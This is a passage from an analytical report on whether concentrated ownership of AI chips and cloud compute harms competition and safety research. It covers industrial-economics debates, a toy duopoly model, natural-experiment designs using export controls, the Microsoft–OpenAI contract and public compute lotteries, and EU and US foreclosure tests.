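Years can pass between a change in who owns chips and any harm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dates chips from when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before the chips are running. Training a model, releasing it and finding customers take longer still. A developer that could not get enough chips in 2025 might not give up until 2027.

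Data about harm also arrive late. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its totals for past years, so a recent year may look safer now than it will later.

Allowing for a delay between concentration and harm reduces the number of observations. The eight quarters provide only four pairs if the delay is one year, and none if it is two. Allowing for a delay also doesn't solve the problem of trends. The correlation between the price of gold and the hyperscalers' share a year earlier is still 0.97. A researcher who tries several delays and reports only the one that fits best could find support for almost any theory.

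Companies can also react to a refusal or a merger before it happens. The start-ups that chose Oracle in 2023 because it had no rival AI model were guarding against a refusal that had not happened. Suppose two cloud companies announce a merger in January and complete it in December, and a developer that rents from both moves to a third company in March. Anyone who compared the months before and after December would count the move as normal business before the merger, and might find that the merger changed nothing.

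### The same mistake in industrial economics

Economists argued for decades over correlations of this kind. From the 1950s, many took the structure-conduct-performance approach, in which the number and size of firms in an industry (structure) shape how those firms behave (conduct), which in turn determines prices and profits (performance). They compared industries, often found higher profits in the more concentrated ones, and concluded that a few large firms were colluding, openly or tacitly, to keep prices high.

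The best-known objection came from Harold Demsetz, an economist at UCLA, who reasoned that high profits in concentrated industries might be due to large firms performing better. *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) traces the idea to a remark he heard about, that General Motors, then by far the largest American car company, was the only one making money. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), Demsetz tested his explanation by comparing the profits of large and small firms. Collusion that raised an industry's prices should benefit its small firms too, but only the large firms earned more in concentrated industries than in others.

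Peltzman (1977), in *The Gains and Losses From Industrial Concentration*, then tried to work out how much of the link between concentration and profit came from higher prices and how much from lower costs. He found both, but the effect on costs was so much larger that he doubted the value of any general legal rule against concentration.

Many economists responded by studying prices instead of profits. They argued that if large firms had grown by being efficient, prices in concentrated markets should be lower, but dozens of studies found them higher. Newmark (2004), in *Price-Concentration Studies*, collects about two dozen quotations, most from people who found this evidence convincing, and argues that the price studies have the same flaw as the work on profits. A firm with a better product can charge more for it and still gain customers. Price and concentration then both rise, and customers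 are no worse off.

Defenders of the price studies thought they could avoid this problem by studying simple products. The economist Leonard Weiss asked whether a high price might be a sign of superiority and answered, "Perhaps for wine in some sense, but surely not for cement." Newmark replies that even identical products are almost never sold under identical conditions. AI models vary in quality, as wines do, and a developer with the best model may charge the most and also need the most chips.

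Newmark's other explanation is market size. A small town might support only two shops, each with few customers to cover its fixed costs, so prices could be high without collusion. He thinks differences in market size may explain the price pattern in *Staples*, a merger case about office-supply shops, where the US Federal Trade Commission blamed weak competition. These arguments show that concentration can be correlated with high prices without causing harm, but they don't rule out harm in any particular town.

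More recent critics object to regressing price on the HHI at all. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton made this case in 2019, and Nathan Miller and co-authors made it about merger reviews in 2022. Price and the HHI both result from demand, costs and firms' decisions. How price changes when the HHI rises by 1,000 points therefore depends on what caused the rise. Jhun (2025), in *Causation, correlation, and market concentration*, agrees that such a regression does not generally reveal a cause, but thinks it can be useful and that the HHI can still serve as an indicator of competition. That seems reasonable for deciding which markets to investigate.

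In a merger, regulators know why the HHI would rise. Nocke and Whinston (2022) argue that regulators screening mergers for price rises by the merged firm should look only at the change in the index and ignore its level. If two companies with 12% of the world's compute each merged, the index would rise by 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 points, and on this view that increase matters more than whether the total is above 1,800. But the hyperscalers increased their share mainly by buying chips faster than everyone else, so a researcher would have to find out what caused the rise.

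Economists still debate what rising concentration means in the American economy as a whole. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, notes that it can mean more market power, or more competition in which efficient firms gain share. Economists have therefore turned to markups, which compare a firm's prices with its costs. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviews studies that follow particular industries over long periods, and finds that technological change mattered a great deal, while the evidence did not point to weak antitrust enforcement. Those industries may be a poor guide to AI, but AI technology is changing so quickly that it would be odd to assume technology matters less there.

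### One concentration score, two prices

A simple model shows why the cause of concentration matters so much. Two cloud companies, A and B, rent out identical chips. If they offer *Q* million chips between them, the price is 10 − *Q* dollars an hour. Each company chooses the number of chips that maximises its own profit, given how many the other offers. If an hour of computing costs A *a* dollars per chip and costs B *b* dollars, then:

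- A offers (10 − 2*a* + *b*) / 3 million chips.
- B offers (10 − 2*b* + *a*) / 3 million chips.
- The price is (10 + *a* + *b*) / 3 dollars.

| Case | A's cost | B's cost | Chips offered by A and B | HHI | Price | Hourly profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | $4 | $4 | 2m and 2m | 5,000 | $6.00 | $4m and $4m |
| A becomes more efficient | $1 | $4 | 4m and 1m | 6,800 | $5.00 | $16m and $1m |
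| A obstructs B | $4 | $6 | 2.7m and 0.7m | 6,800 | $6.67 | $7.1m and $0.4m |
| Both, to a lesser degree | $3 | $5 | 3m and 1m | 6,250 | $6.00 | $9m and $1m |

When company A finds a cheaper way to run its chips, it takes 80% of the market and customers pay a dollar less. Some AI companies do have large cost advantages, as Google does over companies that rent Nvidia chips.

Suppose instead that A's costs stay the same, but A persuades a shared supplier to charge B more. A again ends up with 80% of the market and the HHI is 6,800, but customers pay 67 cents more than they did at the start. A regression of price on the HHI would have a negative slope if most of its data came from markets like the efficient one, and a positive slope if most came from markets with obstruction. Neither slope would predict how prices change when concentration rises in a new market.

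Demsetz's comparison of large and small firms would not help here either. Low profits at small firms are evidence against collusion, because collusion would benefit even a firm that had done nothing to become more efficient. If A and B had equal costs and colluded, for example, they would offer 3 million chips at $7 and each would earn $4.5 million an hour. But the main worry about AI compute is that its owners will exclude rivals, and B loses money both when A is more efficient and when A obstructs it. Finding that smaller companies are struggling would therefore not show whether the large ones were more efficient or had obstructed them.

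### A weak correlation does not prove harmlessness

In the last row of the table, A becomes somewhat more efficient and also obstructs B somewhat. The HHI rises from 5,000 to 6,250 while the price stays at $6, so a researcher would see no relationship between concentration and price. But if A had only become more efficient, the price would have fallen to $5.67. Customers therefore pay 33 cents an hour more because of the obstruction, which a researcher couldn't tell from the price history.

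Short series can hide real effects as well as produce false ones. With eight observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test, and a moderate effect on a harm with many other causes could easily produce a weaker correlation than that. Some effects may also not show up because the supposed cause hardly changed. If Nvidia's dominance of chip design did the same amount of harm every quarter, that harm would not correlate with anything.

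People who deny that concentration is harmful cannot rely on simple trends either. Suppose the price of using an AI model of a given quality fell sharply while the hyperscalers' share rose. Algorithms are improving so quickly that this could happen whether or not concentration was keeping prices higher than they would otherwise be.

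## Finding comparisons that could show an effect

To test whether concentrated compute causes harm, researchers can sometimes compare people whose access to compute changed with similar people whose access did not. Trends over time cannot show whether it does. Four recent changes could serve as natural experiments. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up in stages its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Two public programmes give researchers free time on AI chips: the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in Britain.

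| Change | Whose access changed | Possible comparison | Measurable outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of Microsoft's exclusivity | OpenAI | Other frontier developers | Compute, number of suppliers, time between models | OpenAI negotiated the change itself |
| Export controls | Chinese developers | Developers in other countries | Research topics, model capability | Chinese companies still got chips |
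| Higher rental prices | Developers whose contracts ended in early 2026 | Developers whose contracts ended later | Projects cancelled or delayed | Growing demand for AI raised the prices |
| Public compute | Successful applicants | Applicants who just missed out | Published safety evaluations | Few awards |

### Before and after, with a control group

Economists often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group unaffected by an event from the change in an affected group over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as better algorithms, cancels out. The key assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can check that directly, but it is probably false if the gap between the groups was already widening before the event.

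*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how Chinese programmers reacted to American policy. Jin and colleagues counted forks on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or modify it. They compared forks around four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, and the export rules of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. Forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group, a difference of 0.131. They made the same comparison for other kinds of software, to remove the effect of anything that made Chinese programmers busier in general.

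The result is consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models when chips became harder to get, but the evidence is weak. The researchers inferred nationality from the time of each fork, counting those up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records normally use universal time. If these do too, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The study also covers only five weeks around each event, which is long enough to measure a reaction to the news but probably not the effects of a chip shortage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, which could have increased forks regardless of the export rules.

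Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less compute. But they compared the number of such papers in each country rather than their share of all AI papers. If Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, the gap in paper counts would have widened even without such a shift.

Even with better data, export controls would be an imperfect natural experiment. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese companies obtaining restricted chips and training strong models on weaker chips they could buy legally. If many companies in the affected group lost little access, the estimated effect will be too small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says the controls may have encouraged Chinese owners to keep their systems secret, although it finds little effect on its own coverage. The American government also targeted China because of its progress in AI, so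 the restriction was related to the outcome. Finally, chips that Chinese buyers can't have may go to American buyers, which would help the comparison group and exaggerate the gap.

### A synthetic OpenAI

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later. The companies then loosened the arrangement in three steps:

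- On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had exchanged exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, which let it supply that capacity before OpenAI could go elsewhere. It also approved OpenAI building more capacity, mainly for research and training.
- On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up the right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
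- On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Until then, OpenAI had to offer its API, which lets other companies build on its models, exclusively through Azure.

The first two steps changed where OpenAI could get compute, while the third mainly changed where it could sell. A study of supply should therefore focus on the 2025 dates.

When an event affects only one company, researchers can use synthetic control. They build a weighted average of unaffected companies that matches the affected one before the event, then check whether the two diverge afterwards. For example, a synthetic OpenAI might be 60% Anthropic and 40% Meta, if that mixture had grown like OpenAI before 2025. This assumes the match would have continued without the event. The result is not credible if the mixture tracks OpenAI poorly before 2025, or if the same method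 finds equally large effects for companies whose contracts did not change.

There is too little data to do this well. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, with no obvious jump after Microsoft loosened its terms, though new data centres take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, faster than OpenAI's. But without an estimate for 2023, nobody can tell whether Anthropic was already growing faster. There are also too few companies. With four for comparison, OpenAI would have the largest gap by chance one time in five, so even a perfect match could not pass the usual 5% significance test.

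Other events also coincided with the change. NBC San Diego (2025) reported that Microsoft disclosed its new terms as part of the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. If OpenAI's compute later grew unusually fast, the cause could be Stargate's money rather than the freedom to use other suppliers. OpenAI's growing need for compute may also have caused both the renegotiation and the later growth. Dating the change to April 2026 would be worse, because OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

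The comparison companies are also affected. index.vn reports that in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion with Amazon over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion deal. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, so the comparison would overstate OpenAI's gain if some of it came at Anthropic's expense.

### Tracing what happened in a single case

With one company and so few data points, examining how the decisions were made may be more useful. Process tracing tests a claim about a single case by looking for evidence that must be present if the claim is true and evidence that would be surprising if it were false.

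If Microsoft used its exclusivity to hold OpenAI back, OpenAI must at some point have wanted more compute than Microsoft supplied. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking this claim is 50% likely. They would expect to find records of unmet requests 95% of the time if the claim were true, and 40% of the time if it were false, because Microsoft might have run out of chips. Finding no such records would lower the estimate to about 8%, while finding them would raise it only to about 70%.

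An investigator would be much more likely to find an internal instruction to delay OpenAI's chips so that Microsoft's own models could catch up if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the chance of finding one is 20% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Finding one would raise the estimated probability that the claim is true from 50% to 95%. Failing to find one would lower it only to about 45%, because companies seldom write such instructions down.

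These percentages are invented, and the method depends on choosing reasonable ones before looking at the evidence. It also assumes that the researcher has seen a fair sample of the records. Evidence is weak if it would be just as likely under an innocent explanation. For example, index.vn reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. That is some evidence that the contract had drawbacks for OpenAI. But the complaint concerned sales, not the supply of chips, and a revenue chief would want more sales channels whatever Microsoft's motives were. Documents that courts or regulators force companies to hand over will usually be more informative.

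### Contracts that end at the wrong time

The rise in rental prices affected many developers at once, which makes a larger comparison possible. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the cost of renting 64 chips for a year rose from about $950,000 to $1.32 million.

The size of the rise depends on the chip and the type of contract. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the on-demand rental prices that cloud companies post. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the H100 and other chips of roughly its generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and posted prices often lag behind prices in the contracts under which developers rent most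 chips. Posted prices can also jump at a single provider. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% on 1 October 2026.

A researcher could compare developers whose contracts ended in February 2026 with those whose contracts ended in February 2027. If both groups signed two or three years earlier, neither could have known when renewing would be expensive. The outcome might be the number of projects each developer cancelled or the size of its next training run. This is a difference-in-differences design with groups defined by contract end date, so the outcome should have followed similar trends in both groups before prices rose.

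The contracts should also be the same length. SemiAnalysis reports that large AI developers sign for four or five years and smaller ones mostly for one to three, so comparing long contracts with short ones would largely mean comparing big companies with small ones. The researcher would also need to see the renewal terms, because some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Price alone understates the problem for developers who could find nothing to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out.

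A well-designed study of contract dates could show how expensive compute affects a small developer, but it would not show that concentration made compute expensive. Prices might have risen just as much if ownership of the chips had been spread across many companies. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of the price rise. SemiAnalysis also blames a jump in memory prices, which made servers so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres.

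### A cut-off in application scores

Applicants who only just miss out on an award from a public compute programme are probably similar to those who only just get one. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups. It assumes that nothing relevant except the award changes abruptly at the funding line. This assumption has probably failed if the successful group was already publishing much more before applying. It has probably also failed if unusually many applicants score just above the line, which suggests that someone adjusted the scores of favourites.

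AIRR's scoring has some advantages for such a study. Each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals and rates them from one to five stars, according to *Additional Information* (2026) from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder of research. UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports an earlier trial of this kind of review, in which the consistency of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. That implies about 0.5 with five. Luck in the choice of reviewers therefore decides many close cases, which helps a researcher because it makes applicants just above and just below the cutoff more alike.

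Suppose a programme funds teams with an average score above 3.7, and a researcher follows for two years the 200 teams closest to that cutoff. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Average score | Teams | Result | Safety evaluations published per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 50 | Refused | 0.7 |
| 3.6 | 50 | Refused | 0.9 |
| 3.8 | 50 | Funded | 1.6 |
| 4.0 | 50 | Funded | 1.8 |

Funded teams published an average of 1.7 evaluations and refused teams published 0.8, a gap of 0.9. Some of that gap arose because the funded teams were better. On both sides of the funding line, teams published 0.2 more evaluations for each extra 0.2 stars. Funded teams scored 0.4 stars higher on average, which accounts for 0.4 evaluations. The estimated effect of the award is the remaining 0.5 evaluations.

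The next step is to work out how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the number of evaluations varies between teams with the same score by a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is:

1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100 + 0.4²/2) = 0.47

The first two terms come from having 100 teams on each side. The third comes from estimating how strongly publications rise with score. Its denominator is 2 because each of the 200 teams is 0.1 stars from its own side's average, and 200 × 0.1² = 2.

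The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 evaluations, so the award may have had no effect. A study this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level only if the true effect is at least about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.3 evaluations per team. That is more than the refused teams published in total. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 would take about 1,400 teams near the line.

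Actual AIRR rounds are much smaller. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered 2 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. The *AI open access call* of 2026 offered up to 8 million hours, enough for at most 160 projects. It gave priority to fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research, so few of its applicants are likely to publish safety evaluations. A researcher would have to combine many rounds, or study a more common outcome such as the number of papers published on any topic.

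Refused teams can also get compute elsewhere, by renting it or by using another UKRI scheme that gives up to 10,000 GPU hours. Suppose 90% of winning teams use their award and 30% of refused teams get similar compute from another source. The award then increases the share of teams with access by 60 percentage points. If the award's effect is 0.5 evaluations per team, the effect of access is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.8. The smallest access effect the study could reliably detect rises from 1.3 to about 2.2.

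### Lotteries

Under its AIRR rules, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and can choose partly at random among good applications when there is not enough compute for all of them. This may allow a better comparison than a cut-off. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so researchers would not need to estimate how publications rise with score. With 200 teams in a lottery, half of them winners, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.47 to 0.21, and the smallest detectable effect from 1.3 evaluations to 0.6. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would take about 280 teams instead of 1,400.

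This comparison only works if UKRI follows the draw and researchers can track both winners and losers. Large differences in what the two groups had published before the draw would suggest that someone had interfered with it. If losers were less likely to answer a follow-up survey, the comparison could be biased even after a fair draw. Counting publications from public records would mostly avoid that problem.

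A lottery for research grants can help measure what the grants achieve, even if it doesn't lead to better awards. The UK Metascience Unit thinks there is too little evidence to call lotteries a highly effective way of awarding grants.

### What the programmes have evaluated

Neither programme appears to have published a comparison of recipients with similar unsuccessful applicants. The US National Science Foundation, which leads NAIRR, reports in *NAIRR at 2 years* that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. One team, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Public compute is meant to support this kind of safety research, but the team might have done it anyway with rented chips.

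NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed an evaluation of the NAIRR pilot for the 2026 financial year. It would use interviews, document review and descriptive analysis in one of three areas, which included "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Those methods could show how teams used their compute and where they had trouble, but the plan did not mention a control group. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, NAIRR decides on requests every month, so it should have records of many small rounds that researchers could combine.

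Britain's Metascience Unit evaluated the review process, not the compute. It found that having applicants review one another sped up decisions by 53–65% compared with typical UKRI calls.

The other research on access to compute is mostly correlational. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more-cited work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) casts some doubt on that link. Either pattern could arise even if compute had little effect, because strong research groups attract both chips and citations. *The Role of Computing Resources* also reports that the median accepted paper used only four GPUs. If safety evaluations typically use similarly little compute, having more may matter a great deal for a few projects and very little for most.

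### One recipient or the whole market

Even a perfect lottery would only show what compute does for the teams that receive it. The claims about concentration are about what would happen to everyone if ownership were different. For safety evaluations, the two are related roughly like this:

Effect of concentration per team = (change in compute per team due to concentration × effect of each unit of compute) + effects by other routes

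A lottery estimates the effect of each unit of compute, but not how concentration changes the amount each team has. Suppose 100,000 GPU hours lead to 0.5 more evaluations in the lottery, and the effect is proportional to the hours. If concentration leaves each team with 20,000 fewer hours than it would otherwise have, it reduces evaluations by 0.1 per team. If the hyperscalers' investment instead leaves each team with 20,000 more hours, concentration increases evaluations by 0.1 per team.

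The lottery cannot detect effects that fall equally on winners and losers. Both groups work in a market where a few companies own most of the compute. If researchers in both groups avoid criticising those companies because they may need their chips or grants later, the lottery would show no difference between them, however much scrutiny was lost. So a finding that extra compute makes no difference would not prove concentration harmless either.

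Awards can also affect people who don't get them. Isambard-AI, the larger of AIRR's two original supercomputers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, too few to affect the world price. A programme a hundred times as large would need more than 3% of the world's running compute as of the end of 2025, and could make chips more expensive for everyone else. Losing teams might also benefit from the programme by using software that winning teams publish. The gap between winners and losers would then understate how much the programme helped.

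Researchers can measure some of these side effects by varying how many applicants win. Suppose a funder chose ten research fields at random and gave compute to 60% of good applicants in each, but to 20% in ten other fields. If losing teams published less in the heavily funded fields than in the others, some of the winners' gains would have come from the losing teams. Comparing all applicants in the two sets of fields, winners and losers together, would give the programme's net effect on a field.

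That would still be the effect of handing out public compute, not of changing who owns the rest. To study ownership directly, a researcher needs an event that changes it, such as a merger or a forced sale. Microsoft's retreat from exclusivity gave one large customer more choice of supplier but didn't change who owned the compute, and the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute kept rising in 2025.

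## How to test whether compute owners shut out rivals

A developer that cannot get enough chips may be a victim of foreclosure, or it may have ordered too late or bid too little. Competition authorities use a three-part test to tell the difference. They ask whether the supplier has the *ability* to harm its rival, which depends on how essential the input is and how hard it is to replace. They then ask whether the supplier has an *incentive*, which it does if harming the rival would be profitable. Finally, they look at the *effect* on competition and customers.

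The European Union revised its guidelines for applying this test to mergers in 2026. The new version replaces guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and covers mergers that companies notify after 1 January 2027 (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). Under the draft published in April, a foreclosure case fails if any of the test's three parts is missing (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese*, 2026). Weil, a law firm, predicted few changes between the draft and the final text (*Scale on up*, 2026).

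The 2023 American merger guidelines also cover a company's ability and incentive to shut out rivals. They add the risks that a merged company might see its rivals' confidential information and that rivals might invest less because they fear losing access. The agencies generally infer that a company has or is approaching monopoly power over an input if its share is above 50%. That would apply to Nvidia in chip design, but not to any cloud company's share of the world's compute.

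Merger guidelines don't cover a cloud company that builds its own AI model without buying another company. In Europe, the law on exclusion applies to such a company only if it is dominant. The European Commission adopted separate guidelines for dominant companies in September 2026, and its *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026) gives refusal to supply and exclusive agreements as examples of abuse. A company can defend itself by showing that its conduct was necessary, or that customers gained more than they lost. American law is less likely to require even a monopolist to supply its rivals. A researcher could therefore find that a company shut out rivals without breaking the law.

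### Could the rival get chips elsewhere?

When chips are scarce, market share is a poor guide to a company's ability to shut out rivals. Suppose a developer rents 500,000 chips from a cloud company that has 12% of the world's compute, and all other suppliers together have 100,000 chips free. If the cloud company cut it off, the developer could replace only a fifth of those chips, although other companies own 88% of the compute. Similarly, even a small power company may be essential when electricity demand is high, so some regulators check whether the other suppliers could meet demand without it.

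The answer also depends on what the developer needs the chips for. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, list many alternatives to the largest clouds, including specialised companies such as CoreWeave, space in shared data centres and public supercomputers. They think smaller clouds can compete more easily to run finished models than to train new ones. Public supercomputers often grant access only for a fixed period, which is enough to train a model but not to serve customers. The paper's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, and it came out before the chip shortage of early 2026, so an investigator would need to check whether those alternatives still had spare capacity.

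Moving to another cloud can also be difficult. Meyers and Bourreau point out that a developer that adapts a model with a cloud company's own tools may be able to use the adapted model's outputs but not take the model elsewhere.

A long contract offers some protection, but the Commission's draft gives contracts little weight because they expire and companies can renegotiate them. A contract would count only if it ruled out every practical form of foreclosure and the customer could detect a breach, prove it in court and get it corrected in time. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, objects that such contracts are not so easy to renegotiate. For compute, the Commission seems right to doubt that contracts protect access to future chips, but too doubtful about existing ones. A five-year lease can guarantee a developer the chips it already uses, but it may not entitle the developer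 to the next generation, which it will need to stay at the frontier.

### Harming a rival without refusing it

A supplier can disadvantage a rival while continuing to serve it. Most ways of doing so also have an innocent explanation.

| Form | How it might look in compute | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms | The rival pays more than other customers with similar orders | The rival is more likely to go bankrupt |
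| Slower delivery | The rival gets new chips months after the cloud company's own developers | The rival ordered later or needs more chips in one place |
| Bundling | The rival can rent chips only if it also sells its model through the cloud company | Running the services together costs less |
| Exclusivity | The rival must repay its discounts unless it spends almost its whole budget with one cloud company | The cloud company needs a firm commitment before it builds a data centre |
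| Use of a customer's data | The cloud company's model team learns from usage records that the rival is training a new model | Engineers need the same records to plan capacity |

Discounts are hard to judge, and what a developer must do to keep one matters more than its size. Meyers and Bourreau argue that free credits usually help AI developers by lowering their costs, and that smaller cloud providers can offer them too. They are more concerned about credits that require very high minimum spending, which may stop a developer from using other providers.

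A cloud company could also leave its rival's service unchanged and improve only its own. For example, it might write software that makes its chips 20% faster and give that software only to its own model team. The Commission's draft treats withholding an improvement as a form of worse access if the rival could reasonably have expected to get it without the merger.

### Would refusal pay?

Suppose a cloud company rents $10 billion of computing a year to a developer whose model competes with its own, and earns a 30% profit margin on those rentals. Cutting the developer off would cost the cloud company $3 billion a year in profit. The developer would lose $12 billion of sales, and the cloud company would earn a 50% margin on any of those sales its own model captured. Capturing all of them would earn it $6 billion, so cutting the developer off would be profitable if it captured more than half.

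The Commission's draft uses two numbers to estimate these gains. The *departure rate* is the share of the rival's customers who leave it because of the foreclosure, and the *diversion ratio* is the share of those departing customers who switch to the merged company. If the developer had $20 billion of sales, losing $12 billion would be a departure rate of 60%. The 50% threshold applies to the diversion ratio.

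Investigators can estimate the diversion ratio from records of customers switching or, more crudely, from market shares. If the developer has 40% of the market and the cloud company's model has 15%, the cloud company has a quarter of the remaining sales, so a quarter of the departing customers might switch to it. At that ratio, the cloud company would gain $1.5 billion and lose $3 billion by refusing, so refusal doesn't pay.

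A shortage changes this result. If the cloud company can re-let 80% of the refused capacity at once and at the same price, refusal costs it only $0.6 billion, and the threshold falls to 10%. In general:

Break-even diversion ratio = (1 − share re-let) × rental profit / profit from capturing all the lost sales

Scarcity therefore increases compute owners' incentive to shut out rivals, as well as their ability to do so. The lower threshold was probably more accurate during the shortage of early 2026.

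The rental profit in this formula should be the revenue the cloud company would lose by leaving chips idle, minus the costs it would save. If the 30% is what remains after paying for the chips, it understates the loss, because the company has already bought them. Suppose refusal saves only electricity and staff costs worth 20% of the rental revenue. Leaving all the chips idle would then cost $8 billion, and refusal would not pay even if the cloud company captured every lost sale. Re-letting 80% of the chips would reduce the cost to $1.6 billion and the threshold to 27%, just above the diversion ratio of 25%, so refusal would still not pay. Whether refusal appears profitable can therefore depend on which profit figure an investigator uses.

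The effect on the rival also depends on where the new tenants come from. If they leave another cloud company to rent the refused chips, the rival can rent the chips they vacate and may lose few sales. But if they had been waiting for chips, they leave none behind for the rival to rent. The cloud company that refused the rival may also be unable to re-let all the capacity, because it needs some to serve the customers it wins from the rival.

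### Why higher prices are likelier than refusal

Even when a cloud company would profit from refusing to supply a rival developer, it may profit more by raising its price. If it re-lets 80% of the capacity and the diversion ratio is 25%, refusal earns it an extra $0.9 billion. If the developer earns 40% on the $12 billion of sales at stake, it would pay up to $4.8 billion more to keep its chips. A price rise between those two figures leaves both companies better off than a refusal would. An investigator who looked only for refusals could therefore miss the more likely kind of foreclosure.

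A cloud company with its own AI model can also charge a developer more without making any threats. Suppose the cloud company couldn't rent the developer's capacity to anyone else. If negotiations failed, it would lose $3 billion without a model of its own, but only $1.5 billion if it had one that captured 25% of the developer's lost sales. In a simple bargaining model where the two companies split the gains from a deal evenly, half of that $1.5 billion difference is added to the developer's bill. The bill rises by $750 million, or 7.5%, even though the cloud company would still lose money by refusing a deal.

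The cloud company may also be seeking profits beyond this year. If refusal stopped the developer from training its next model, the cloud company might keep the captured customers for years. At a diversion ratio of 25%, three years of captured sales are worth $4.5 billion, more than the $3 billion cost of leaving the chips idle for one year. The Commission recognises such *dynamic incentives* in its draft, especially where a rival needs scale to survive.

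However, a refusal might also drive away other customers. If developers who rented another $4 billion of computing left, the cloud company would lose $1.2 billion at a 30% margin, more than the $0.9 billion gain in the shortage example. The draft gives this argument little weight without verifiable evidence, and notes that customers are less likely to notice worse service for one or two rivals. For AI there is at least some evidence, since some start-ups chose Oracle in 2023 because it had no competing model. But in a shortage, customers who are worried about a supplier may not find another one.

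### What an equity stake changes

Cloud companies often own part of the developers they supply, which makes refusal more expensive. If the cloud company in the example owns 25% of the developer, it bears a quarter of the developer's $4.8 billion loss, or $1.2 billion.

| Refused capacity re-let at once | Break-even diversion ratio, no stake | Break-even diversion ratio, 25% stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
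| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

With a diversion ratio of 25% and 80% of the capacity rented to other customers, refusing to supply the developer is profitable only if the cloud company has no stake in it. The stake would have less effect if it paid only a fixed return, or if the cloud company planned to sell it soon. The developer's accounting profit is a poor measure of how much value the stake could lose, because many AI developers lose money while their shares are worth a great deal.

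Owning part of one developer gives a cloud company more reason to shut out others. Suppose a cloud company owns a quarter of one developer and refuses to supply another. The refused developer loses $12 billion of sales, and 40% of those sales go to the partly owned developer. If that developer makes a 40% profit on them, the cloud company's share is worth $480 million. Meyers and Bourreau note that investment deals can also give a cloud company access to a developer's data or business plans, so a stake that makes the company less likely to refuse a developer could make it easier to misuse that developer's information.

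### Would customers suffer?

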